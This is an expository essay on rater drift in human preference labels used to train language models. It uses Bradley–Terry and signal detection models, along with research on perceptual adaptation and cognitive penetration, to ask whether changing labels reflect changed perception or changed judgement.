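# Rater drift in human preference labels: perceptual adaptation or changed judgement

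## What rater drift is and what could cause it

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how the same person labels equivalent items. Researchers in educational testing have long studied it in people who score essays and performances. It matters to AI because developers train language models on human judgements of their outputs, and raters may compare outputs for hours. If a rater would choose differently late in the work than early on, the training data contains inconsistent judgements. The outputs may look different to her now, she may apply a different standard to them, or she may have changed her mind about what makes an output good.

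Few studies have measured drift in preference labelling directly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that in the most widely used data sets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so earlier and later ratings can't be compared. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses these judgements.) The closest thing to a direct check comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which researchers paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Because they worried about "labeler drift", the researchers included comparisons between two fixed sources, an early model and human-written reference summaries, in most batches and tracked how often workers preferred one source to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is somewhat reassuring, but the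 rate covers the whole workforce, so two workers who drifted in opposite directions would cancel out, and comparing batches cannot show changes within a shift. Most of the evidence on why raters drift comes from other tasks, so we can only infer that it applies to preference labelling.

### From a choice to a score

A preference label records which of two model outputs a rater preferred for the same prompt. Interfaces differ in how much they let the rater express. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a direction, and notes that almost everyone then reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected output. Few comparisons are labelled by more than one rater. The summarisation researchers usually collected a single label per comparison to get more comparisons, and when two workers judged the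 same pair, they agreed 72% of the time.

Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which gives each output a score and then guides the training of another model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and outputs A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

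The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A preference rate p implies a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that a small change in the rate, from 0.50 to 0.53, shifts the fitted gap by about 0.12.

Suppose a rater flags 30% of borderline replies as harmful in the first hour and 50% in the fourth. A borderline reply might explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, which is useful to a parent but also to someone who means harm. Each flag labels a single reply, but the reward model in this example learns from comparisons. Suppose, then, that the rater compares each borderline reply with a bland refusal of the same prompt, and picks the refusal only when she considers the reply harmful. In the first hour she picks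 the borderline reply 70% of the time, which implies a score gap of about 0.85 in its favour. In the fourth hour she picks it half the time, so the gap is zero. If both hours supply equal numbers of labels, a reward model fitted to all of them gives the borderline reply a 60% win rate and a gap of about 0.41, which doesn't match her standard in either hour.

The formula has no term for time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), a paper on training with preferences that change, points out that standard methods assume a fixed reward, so a real change of preference in the data looks like label noise.

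### What counts as drift

The definition has three conditions, and each excludes something that can pass for drift in a record of labels.

A change in scores counts as rater drift only if the rater stays the same. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human scores for an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and found that two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the upward trend in the raw scores flattened, although the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Anyone who looked only at the raw averages would have missed this improvement because the reviewers had changed.

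The change must also be systematic, meaning that it has a direction. People are inconsistent for many reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%, but the paper does not report which way the other preferences changed. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) do report direction in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of them labelled uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, and later labelled 80 items again without notice. One annotator changed 19 of the 80 labels, but only three changes went into "annoying" and four went out of it, so the annotator was inconsistent but showed no sign of drift towards that label.

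The third condition is that the items must be equivalent. If the fourth hour's replies really are worse, a rater should flag more of them. Zhang and Esposito's model treats each score as the sum of the agent's true state, the rater's severity and noise, and it can separate the first two only if severity stays constant over time. If every rater became stricter by the same amount, the model's estimates would show the agent getting worse.

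Severity is a natural measure for examination marks, where a stricter marker lowers every score. But a preference label records only which output won, so a rater who becomes equally strict towards both outputs may give the same labels as before. Drift affects the label when it applies unequally to the two outputs, as in the example, where the borderline reply is close to the line and the refusal is not.

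### From one item to the next, within a session, between days

Drift can occur over very different lengths of time, the shortest being from one item to the next. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a statistical paper on rated assessments, lists ignoring order as a weakness of common models, since a rating may depend on the items the rater has just seen. Psychologists speak of assimilation when a judgement shifts towards the preceding item or answer, and of contrast when it shifts away. A rater who has just read detailed instructions for a poison might let the household-chemicals reply pass, but flag it after a run of cake recipes. Such effects can average out over a shuffled list, leaving no trend.

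Within a session, the change builds up over minutes or hours, as it does between 30% and 50% in the example. Between days or batches, it can happen in a single step. The second annotator in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study found 5.6% of comparable 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch. The evidence for a trend across the whole labelling order is weak (p = .07). Even if the step is real, its cause is unclear. The researchers had analysed the first round of labelling before the second took place, and someone who has studied an annoying phrase may be quicker to notice it.

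If the rater in the example starts the next morning at 30% again, something about the session raised her rate. If she starts at 50%, the change outlasted the session, but we still wouldn't know whether she would defend it.

### The candidate causes

Perceptual adaptation is a change in how an item appears to the rater, caused by exposure to earlier items. The answer about chemicals might read as more menacing after three hours of mild replies than it would have at the start, and as tame after three hours of vile ones. On this account, the rater's standard stays the same while her perception of the reply changes. She can fail to notice that she has changed because the difference seems to be in the text.

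Changed judgement means that the rater perceives the reply as she did before but judges it differently. She may have shifted her criterion, which is the threshold at which she applies the label "harmful", or changed how much weight she gives each quality when forming a preference. For example, in the first hour she may have let a clear and complete answer outweigh a modest risk, and by the fourth she may give the risk more weight. Either change could produce the rise from 30% to 50%. Choices between two harmless replies would distinguish them, because those choices would change if she cared much less about completeness but not if she had only lowered her threshold for harm.

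Changed values are a special case of changed weighting in which the new weighting lasts beyond the session and the rater endorses it on reflection. Neither condition is enough alone. A rater may stay at 50% for weeks out of habit and be dismayed when she sees the figures. Another may defend the stricter line with conviction one afternoon and drop it by the next morning. The endorsement condition assumes that people can have views about their own preferences. Lambert traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1984 that people have preferences over their preferences, and concludes from it that preferences may be unmeasurable. A choice between two outputs cannot show whether a rater endorses her new weighting, so somebody would have to ask her.

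There is some evidence that people who judge AI outputs revise their standards on purpose. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine developers graded a language model's outputs with a tool that turned their grades into automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any list of names that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. The paper calls this "criteria drift" and compares it to teachers revising a marking scheme as common errors turn up. One participant also gave bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades do not guarantee that a rater's judgement has stayed the same.

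It is less clear that such revisions reflect considered judgement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria people wrote before and after they saw outputs, and found that concrete outputs seemed to narrow attention to what those outputs displayed. It leaves open how much of the drift was genuine and how much was a response to the particular examples. "Most entries should be proper nouns" could be a better standard, or it could be a lower one that users settled for after seeing a mediocre model's outputs. A rater may also change because practice has made her better at the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports low agreement between people's labels for the same texts before and after a long period of annotation (a mean of 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and observes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

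Response bias is a tendency to give or avoid a particular answer whatever the item is. A rater who has heard that the company punishes missed harms more than false alarms might press "harmful" whenever she hesitates. A rater comparing two replies might favour the one on the left. Response bias is closely related to a criterion shift, and signal detection theory, the standard model of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, describes both with the same parameter. Unlike a criterion shift, a pure response bias would also add flags to plainly harmless replies, such as cake recipes.

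Fatigue is a more plausible cause of the example's rise from 30% to 50% than it first appears. A rater who stopped reading and answered at random would flag half of all items without any change of standard. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning* distinguishes drift, in which a scorer's style or understanding of a concept changes and makes the scores more lenient or severe, from fatigue, in which a tired scorer makes errors. In practice, tired raters rarely answer completely at random. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in seven batches. Agreement between them, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.60, and the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the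 end. Longer runs are consistent with raters paying less attention. But the best predictor of disagreement was the time between the annotators' work on the same tweet, and the later batches coincided with university deadlines, so fatigue plausibly contributed but is hard to isolate.

Fatigue also differs from the causes above because it is a condition of the rater that could act through any of them. A tired rater may lower her threshold, or start to resent long answers and give more weight to brevity. The same is true of sustained distress, which shifts what raters prefer according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's rater-state hypothesis.

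The last possible cause is a change in the items themselves. This is not strictly rater drift, but it looks the same in a record that contains only labels. It is a real possibility in preference labelling because the model being trained keeps changing. The summarisation researchers drew their batches from a variety of models with no systematic plan, which is one reason they needed fixed comparisons. If a new model version entered the queue at lunchtime and answered dangerous questions more freely, the rater's 50% could be as accurate as her 30%.

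### Why the cause matters

These explanations require incompatible repairs. If the rater was exhausted, or if earlier items had distorted how she perceived the replies, the fourth hour's labels contain an error that the developer should correct or discard. If she had worked out over three hours what makes a reply dangerous, the fourth hour's labels reflect her better judgement, and the developer should revisit those from the first. Several participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* wanted to go back and change their early grades in this way. If the items had changed, the labels from both hours are sound and any correction would make them less accurate. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Those can reveal that labels have shifted, but routinely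 returning every rater to her original standard would undo considered changes along with mistakes.

A developer should not necessarily adopt every change a rater endorses. Companies give raters instructions, and Lambert lists whether raters follow those instructions or their own values as an open question. If a rater comes to believe, sincerely and permanently, that any mention of dangerous chemicals is harmful, her values have changed, and she may also have stopped following the instructions. Her later labels may then be poor evidence of what the developer asked her to judge, even though they are good evidence of what she now prefers.

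## What the formal models can and cannot separate

A company that wants to know why a rater's answers changed usually has only the answers. If a rater flags 30% of borderline replies in the first hour and 50% in the fourth, the standard model of yes-or-no decisions cannot show whether the replies looked worse to her or her standard became stricter. Asking raters to compare two outputs removes part of this ambiguity but introduces another.

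### Flagging a single reply

Signal detection theory describes a judgement in two steps. The item produces an internal response, which is a single number for how harmful the reply seems at that moment, and the rater answers "harmful" if the number exceeds her threshold. The same reply does not always produce the same number. In the textbook version, which *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2022), edited by De Brigard and Sinnott-Armstrong, illustrates with a detection task, each internal response comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the distribution for a reply has mean m and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is t, then

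$$P(\text{harmful}) = \Phi(m - t)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose that the borderline reply about household chemicals has a mean m of 0.5 and the rater's threshold t is 1.0. She flags the reply 31% of the time. If three hours of mild replies make it seem more menacing, raising its mean by 0.5, she flags it 50% of the time. If it seems the same but she lowers her threshold by 0.5, she also flags it 50% of the time. The formula contains only the difference between m and t, so no number of labels for this reply could show which of them changed.

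Adding other replies helps with a different question. Suppose that experts have sorted the replies into harmful and acceptable ones, and that the borderline reply counts as acceptable. The hit rate H is the share of harmful replies that the rater flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of acceptable replies that she flags. Signal detection theory combines them into two measures, for which Gao, Chen and Rahnev (2024), in *Dynamics of sensory and decisional biases in perceptual decision making*, give the usual formulas:

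$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here z is the inverse of Φ and converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two kinds of reply, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those means, and it is negative when the rater flags readily. If the harmful replies have a mean of 2.0, the example gives these values.

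| Situation | Harmful replies flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Threshold falls by 0.5 | 93% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| All replies seem worse by 0.5 | 93% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Only harmful replies seem worse by 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.50 |

A stricter threshold and a general change in how the replies appear to the rater give identical rows. Fatigue would look different if it made the rater's responses noisier. Doubling the noise would halve d′, raising the flags on acceptable replies from 31% to 40% and lowering those on harmful replies from 84% to 69%. The model can therefore show whether raters have become worse at telling the replies apart or more ready to flag them, but not why they flag more readily.

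### The dispute over c

Psychologists have often taken a change in d′ as evidence of changed perception and a change in c as evidence of a changed decision. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in c can just as well be perceptual. They demonstrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who classified lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as short or long. The observers' threshold stayed at 6 cm, and the tails affected only how long the lines looked. The tails changed c but not d′, so the usual rule would have wrongly attributed the illusion to a changed decision. When Witt and colleagues simulated a response bias instead, they got similar values of d′ and c to those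 in the first simulation.

An erratum to the article followed in 2016, and a Colorado State University page, *Demos and Code*, lists the code for it. The equivalence follows from the formulas, and the hand calculations in the table above reproduce it, so it does not depend on the simulation.

Witt and colleagues also make an exception for experiments in which the observer has to detect whether a signal is present, and the manipulation can change how the signal appears but has no effect when it is absent. Only one of the two distributions then moves, as in the last row of the table. They conclude that a perceptual bias then changes d′, while c reflects only decisions. This is not quite right with the usual formula, because c also changes when the midpoint between the two distributions moves. In the last row, c goes from −0.25 to −0.50 although the threshold stays where it was. The false alarm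 rate is the better guide here, because it stays at 31% unless the threshold moves.

When two objects on a display move towards each other and could either pass through each other (stream) or bounce, people report more bounces if a sound plays as the objects meet. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c (response bias) but not d′ (sensitivity), and attributed the effect to decisions. Witt and colleagues objected that the data would have been the same if the sound had really made the objects look as if they bounced. *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli* reverses the task to answer this objection. Participants had to detect a weak tone while watching objects stream or bounce. They detected it equally well in both cases, but were more willing to report it when the objects bounced. In a second experiment, with an ambiguous display, they mostly saw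 a bounce whenever they reported a tone, even if none had played. The study concludes that the effect comes from decisions.

The false reports are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. In signal detection theory, a false alarm occurs when noise pushes the internal response over the threshold, so the participants may have had a real impression of a tone. In any case, the study supports a decisional explanation of this one effect by changing the task, and it does not affect the general argument about c.

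The exception is unlikely to help with harmfulness labels. An acceptable reply is also a stimulus, which the rater reads just as she reads a harmful one, so whatever makes harmful replies seem worse to her can do the same to acceptable ones. A company could use the false alarm rate to track her threshold only if there were some reason to think that acceptable replies still seemed the same to her.

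### Adding a second measure

If the labels cannot settle the question, a researcher can try to measure the appearance separately. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) showed 138 students a series of lines for half a second each. The students learned only after each line disappeared whether to classify it as shorter or longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length on the screen. One group saw lines with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, another saw more lines of one kind than of the other, and a third received a higher penalty for one kind of mistake.

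All three manipulations moved the criterion, with effects of 0.67 standard deviations for the arrowheads, 0.79 for the uneven mix and 1.08 for the penalties. The arrowheads also changed the reproduced lengths, by 1.29 standard deviations, while the effects of the mix and the penalties on those lengths were close to zero (0.15 and −0.12). People who expected more long lines answered "long" more often, but apparently did not see the lines as longer. But they knew about the mix before they started, so the result may not apply to a rater who sees fewer and fewer harmful replies without being told.

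It is also hard to think of an equivalent for text. A rater can't redraw how menacing a reply seemed. She could choose the closest match from a set of reference replies, but if everything had come to seem more menacing, the reference replies would too, and the distortions would cancel out. Perception researchers call the failure to notice this cancellation the El Greco fallacy.

Response times are easier to collect. Drift-diffusion models use them, and assume that noisy evidence accumulates gradually until it reaches one of two boundaries, which decides the answer. A bias can give one answer a head start or make evidence for it accumulate faster. A head start matters most in quick decisions, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that the uneven mix and the penalties had their strongest effect on the fastest answers, whereas the illusion affected fast and slow answers about equally.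 But the uneven mix and the penalties also changed the rate of accumulation, and in one experiment the penalties changed it more than the illusion did. The researchers conclude that the models can show a difference between manipulations when the same task includes several of them, but cannot classify a single bias as perceptual or not. A labelling operation has a harder problem because it has one unexplained change and no known illusion to compare it with. Its raters also take far longer to compare two replies than the students in these experiments took to judge a line.

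Another proposal is to ask people how confident they are. If a rater's threshold has moved but replies seem the same to her as before, she might still feel least sure about those at her old threshold. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with the same three manipulations, analysing data from 204 participants. The point of lowest confidence moved in all three conditions, including the two in which reproduced length again showed no effect. It moved whether people gave their confidence with the answer or afterwards. In an exploratory analysis, the illusion shifted confidence more than answers, while the uneven mix and the penalties shifted answers more. Comparing the sizes of the two shifts might therefore help distinguish a change in appearance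 from a moved threshold, but confidence alone does not measure appearance.

Gao and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to rater drift because it followed changes within a session. Normal faces can look grotesque when they are flashed in rapid succession in the corner of the eye. In each of ten blocks, 27 participants judged whether either of the last two faces really was distorted. On half the trials, one was. At first, participants said "distorted" far more often after 15 flashes than after a single flash, but this difference had disappeared by the last three blocks. A separate group of 20 people saw only normal faces and rated how distorted they looked, and these ratings did not decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the illusion stayed as strong as before and that people learned to correct for it.

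Sensitivity rose slightly in the illusion condition, which could have explained part of the change. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with upside-down faces. Sensitivity then changed equally in both conditions, and the bias still faded. Two weaknesses remain. The ratings came from different people, and a rating of "major distortion" also requires a threshold. The participants also knew about the illusion in advance, whereas nobody tells preference raters that hours of rating may have distorted how they read a reply.

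Here, the bias in people's answers disappeared even though the distortion in what they saw apparently did not. A rater of AI outputs who corrected herself in a similar way could flag 30% of replies all day even as they looked worse and worse to her. The flat rate would then hide the fact that her perception and her judgement had shifted in opposite directions.

### Why earlier items would matter at all

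Signal detection theory allows for changes in how items appear to a rater and in the rater's threshold, but it does not explain what causes them. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how earlier items influence a judgement. Three of these accounts make specific predictions about a rater who has just read many mild replies.

Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, from the 1940s, holds that people judge an item against a neutral point that follows their experience. In its usual form, the neutral point A is a weighted geometric mean:

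$$A = S^p B^q R^r, \qquad p + q + r = 1$$

S stands for the items the rater has been judging, B for the background and R for the residue of earlier experience. Suppose that for one rater S has a weight of 0.5, B and R have weights of 0.25 each, and B and R both equal 4 on a scale of harm. After a run of replies at 8, her neutral point is about 5.7, so a reply at 4 falls on the harmless side. After a run of replies at 2, her neutral point is about 2.8, and the same reply falls on the harmful side.

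Drift in a rater's "harmful" labels could reflect a real change in how replies come across to her, or a change in how she uses the word. A midwife who calls a newborn big means big for a newborn, and a rater might likewise come to use "harmful" to mean "harmful for this batch".

Adaptation-level theory summarises the recent items by their average. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he published in 1965, also takes account of how they are spread out. It assumes that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes and partly by its rank:

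$$J_i = w\,\frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} + (1 - w)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

J is the judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, S is the item's value, N is the number of items in the context and w is the weight of the range.

Suppose a rater judges a borderline reply with a harm value of 4, giving equal weight to its position in the range and its rank, and flags anything with a judgement above 0.5. If the context consists of replies at 0, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the borderline reply lies 40% of the way up the range and ranks second lowest, so its judgement is (0.40 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.325 and she does not flag it. In a milder context, with replies at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, it is still 40% of the way up the range but ranks second highest. Its judgement rises to 0.575, and she flags it. If the reply at 10 is replaced by one at 5, the range shrinks and the judgement rises to 0.775. A single extreme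 reply can therefore lower the judgement of a borderline one, even when most of the others are mild.

Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams's 1984 criterion-setting theory is explicitly about the threshold. The threshold has a long-term setting and two short-term adjustments that fade with time. Stabilisation moves it towards recent internal responses, which keeps it where it can divide the items and produces contrast with earlier ones. Tracking moves it to make the last answer more likely again, which is sensible when things tend to persist, and this produces assimilation to earlier answers.

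As a rough illustration of stabilisation, suppose that each mild reply produces a response of 0 and moves the threshold a tenth of the way towards 0. If we ignore fading and tracking, seven mild replies lower the threshold from 1.0 to 0.48. The borderline reply from the signal detection example has a mean of 0.5, so the rater would then flag it 51% of the time instead of 31%. Tracking would work against this, because each "acceptable" answer would make another more likely.

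All three theories can predict that a rater flags more borderline replies after a stretch of mild ones, though they attribute the change to different causes. A good fit to the labels is therefore weak evidence for any one of them. Mühlbauer found the same problem with colours in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. In two experiments, people's boundary for "blue" shifted when blue stimuli became more or less frequent, which confirmed an earlier finding on prevalence. Both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory could predict the size of the shift and its course over time.

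Mühlbauer also asked people to judge the similarity of colours without using category labels. One group saw equal numbers from both categories and the other saw 90% from one of them. The groups' similarity judgements also differed. A threshold for the word "blue" has no obvious role in this task, so the result counts against an explanation based on that threshold alone. It does not establish that the colours looked different to the two groups, since similarity is a judgement too and people may have given more weight to the differences that were common in their set. The work is a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, and colours are much simpler than replies from a language model.

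### Comparing two replies

Some rater drift has no effect on preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model, because only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose output A has a score of 1.2 for a rater and output B has a score of 0.4, so she prefers A 69% of the time. If everything seems better to her after lunch and both scores rise by 0.5, the difference is still 0.8 and she still prefers A 69% of the time. The same is true if she becomes stricter and both scores fall by 0.5. A common shift cancels whether it comes from appearance or from judgement, so a company that collects only comparisons would neither see it nor need to correct for it.

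The cancellation fails if the rater uses a threshold inside the comparison. Let A be the borderline reply and B a bland refusal that she never flags as harmful, and suppose she takes 1.0 off the score of any reply she does flag. She prefers A to B 69% of the time when she lets A pass and 45% of the time when she flags it. If she flags A 31% of the time, she prefers it 62% of the time overall. If she flags it 50% of the time, the overall figure falls to 57%. As before, either a lower threshold or a more menacing appearance would produce this fall.

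A tendency to choose the output on the left can also persist in comparisons. Suppose it adds 0.4 to the score of whichever output is on the left. The rater then chooses A 77% of the time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. Showing the same pairs in both orders reveals the tendency, and random placement largely averages it out. Neither method shows whether she favours that side of the screen or whether the output she reads first seems better to her.

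A change can also shrink the difference between the scores. If the gap between A and B falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the rater prefers A 60% of the time instead of 69%. The two replies may have come to look more alike to her, or she may still see the difference but care about it half as much. Tiredness could also explain the drop if it makes her answer less consistently, because doubling the noise in the Bradley–Terry model has the same effect on her choices as halving the gap. None of these changes can make her prefer B more often than A.

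A change in how a rater weights different qualities can reverse her preference between two outputs. Suppose her score for an output is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its warmth. Output A has 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, and output B has 0.3 and 1.0. If she gives accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5, A scores 1.1 and B scores 0.8, and she prefers A 57% of the time. If she swaps the weights, A scores 0.70 and B scores 1.15, and she prefers A 39% of the time. When placement is random and there are enough labels to rule out chance, a common shift or simple fatigue is not enough to explain such a reversal.

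Adaptation can also cause a reversal if it affects some qualities more than others, because it then alters the balance between them. Suppose that hours of effusive replies make B seem less warm, lowering its apparent warmth from 1.0 to 0.6, while A seems as cool as ever at 0.2. If the rater keeps her original weights, B's score falls to 0.6 and she prefers A 62% of the time instead of 57%. A rater who perceived the warmth of both replies as before but halved its weight, from 0.5 to 0.25, would also prefer A 62% of the time. Someone who has read many very long replies may likewise stop noticing the difference between 300 words and 500, and her labels would look as if she had stopped caring about length.

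The reason is visible if the model includes a term for how strongly each difference comes across:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k g_k (a_k - b_k)}}$$

For each quality k, a and b are the original values of the two outputs, w is the weight the rater gives that quality, and g is the factor by which adaptation stretches or shrinks the apparent difference. In the example, g for warmth is 0.5. The labels depend only on the product of w and g, so no number of comparisons could separate the two. If differences in accuracy seemed half as large and differences in warmth twice as large, the rater would prefer A 39% of the time with her original weights, exactly as if she had swapped them. Adaptation has this effect only when it changes the apparent difference between the outputs. A shift in warmth alone would cancel if it made both outputs seem less warm by the same amount.

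This equivalence is an inference from the model, not a finding about people who rate AI outputs. Only data can show whether adaptation to warmth or length is ever strong enough to matter in practice. The model does suggest a test, which is to ask raters which of two replies is warmer. A rater who has only changed her weights should answer as well as before. If the replies have come to seem equally warm to her, her answers should move towards chance. Fatigue could have the same effect, but it should also affect her answers about accuracy.

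## Whether values can change what a rater perceives

The comparison model has separate terms for how much a rater cares about a quality (w) and how strongly that quality comes across to her (g). But w would affect g if caring more about danger made a reply read as more dangerous. When a belief, desire or value directly changes perceptual experience, philosophers and psychologists call it cognitive penetration. They have argued for decades about whether it happens. Their examples are mostly pictures, sounds and single words, and none of the experiments below involved people who rate AI outputs.

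### Encapsulated or penetrable

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic argument against cognitive penetration in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) summarises Fodor's view that perception is fast, automatic, inflexible and encapsulated, meaning that it has no access to what the person believes or wants. Illusions are the usual evidence. Someone who knows that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still sees one as longer.

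In 1999, Zenon Pylyshyn defended the narrower claim that beliefs do not penetrate "early vision", the first stages of visual processing. This leaves open whether they affect the resulting experience. He also stressed that penetration requires a rational connection between what a person thinks and what she sees. A rater who cries over a distressing reply sees blurred text, but her distress has not penetrated her vision in this sense, because the blur has no logical connection with what upset her.

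On the other side, Fiona Macpherson argued in 2012 that beliefs can change the colours people experience, perhaps indirectly, through mental imagery. Susanna Siegel asked in the same year how this kind of influence would affect perception as a source of evidence. In her best-known example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and the belief makes his face look angry. If she then treats his face as confirmation, she is reasoning in a circle. A rater who has decided that questions about chemicals come from poisoners might make the same mistake. Her belief would make a reply to such a question seem menacing, and she would take the menace as support for the belief.

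Block's position lies between the two. He thinks that perception and thought differ in kind, but that thought often influences perception. Part of his evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Leonard and colleagues, who recorded from the surface of the brain in patients being examined for seizures. The patients heard a word in which noise replaced one sound, so it could have been "faster" or "factor". They almost always reported hearing one or the other. Their auditory cortex recreated the missing sound at about the time a real one would have registered, after activity in a frontal area that processes context.

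Block concludes that a cognitive area influenced a perceptual one while the two remained distinct. The psychologists Anne Cutler and Dennis Norris dispute this kind of interpretation, and have argued since 2000 that speech recognition never needs feedback from cognition to perception. In any case, the experiment concerns an ambiguous sound and the words around it, and nothing in it depended on what the listener valued.

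### Firestone and Scholl's six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, examined the experimental evidence that what people think or value can change what they perceive, which by their count included more than 160 papers since 1995. They found none of it convincing and attributed the results to six pitfalls: looking only for confirming evidence, confusing perception with judgement, letting participants guess what the experimenter wants, comparing stimuli that differ in simple visual ways, ignoring the effects of attention, and confusing perception with memory.

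Confusing perception with judgement matters most for rater drift. A person can see that a shoe is red, but can only judge that it is expensive. Size and distance are harder to classify because people can both see and judge them. In 2004, Witt and colleagues found that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. The target may have looked farther away to the heavy-ball throwers, or they may have reasoned that a target so hard to reach must be distant. In 2009, Woods and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking some participants how far away the target looked and others how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. The weight of the ball affected only the second group's estimates.

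Darts players show a similar pattern. People who threw badly gave smaller estimates of the target's size, but this link disappeared when experimenters told them beforehand that the darts were faulty, apparently because they could then blame the darts instead of the target.

Witt and colleagues defend their position with experiments in which people act instead of giving an estimate, for example by throwing a ball to where they see an object. They argue that such an action does not involve a judgement. Firestone and Scholl reply with the example of a car's passenger-side mirror, which makes objects look farther away than they are. An experienced driver who had to throw a ball at something in the mirror would correct for this, so her throw would reflect what she knew as well as what she saw. Witt reviewed the research on action again in 2017 and concluded that it avoids all six pitfalls, but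 Firestone and Scholl still deny this.

A company could ask its raters how menacing a reply reads and, separately, how harmful it is, all things considered, modelling both questions on Woods and colleagues' instructions. If only the second answer changed over a session, that would suggest changed judgement. A change in both would be harder to interpret, because reporting how something reads also requires judgement.

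Firestone and Scholl proposed a related check, the overgeneralization test, in a separate 2015 paper, *When do ratings implicate perception versus judgment?* If an effect on ratings also appears where perception cannot be responsible, then a change in judgement is enough to produce it. For example, desire and ease of action change people's estimates of how far away a visible object is, but they also change estimates of the distance to places people cannot see at the time, such as Coney Island or their own office.

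The equivalent test for a rater would be to judge some replies from a one-sentence description, without reading them. If she became stricter about these replies by the same amount as about the ones she read, a changed judgement would be the simpler explanation for both, because the wording of replies she hadn't read could not have come to seem worse to her. The test is less conclusive with text than with distance, however, because the description is also text and might sound worse to her by the fourth hour.

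Participants may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. People who wear a heavy backpack tend to give steeper estimates of a hill's slope, but the effect disappeared when Durgin and colleagues told them that the backpack held monitoring equipment. In a later study, more than 75% of people who received an unexplained backpack believed that it was there to alter their estimates. In *Task demand not so damning*, Balcetis and Cole (2016) object that cover stories create expectations of their own. They add that Firestone and Scholl challenge their work on whether valuable objects look closer by citing an experiment that never reproduced the original effect. This criticism is fair because showing that expectations can change people's answers does not show that they did so in the original study. Firestone and Scholl respond that researchers should still ask participants what they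 thought the experiment was about, and that an effect would be more convincing if it held among those who never guessed its purpose.

Levin and Banaji's 2006 study of faces, which Macpherson and others cite, is one of the best-known results in favour of cognitive penetration. A Black face looked darker than a White face even though the two images had the same average luminance. Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces until most observers said they were the same race. Those observers still judged the image made from the Black face to be darker, so differences in shading were enough to produce the effect.

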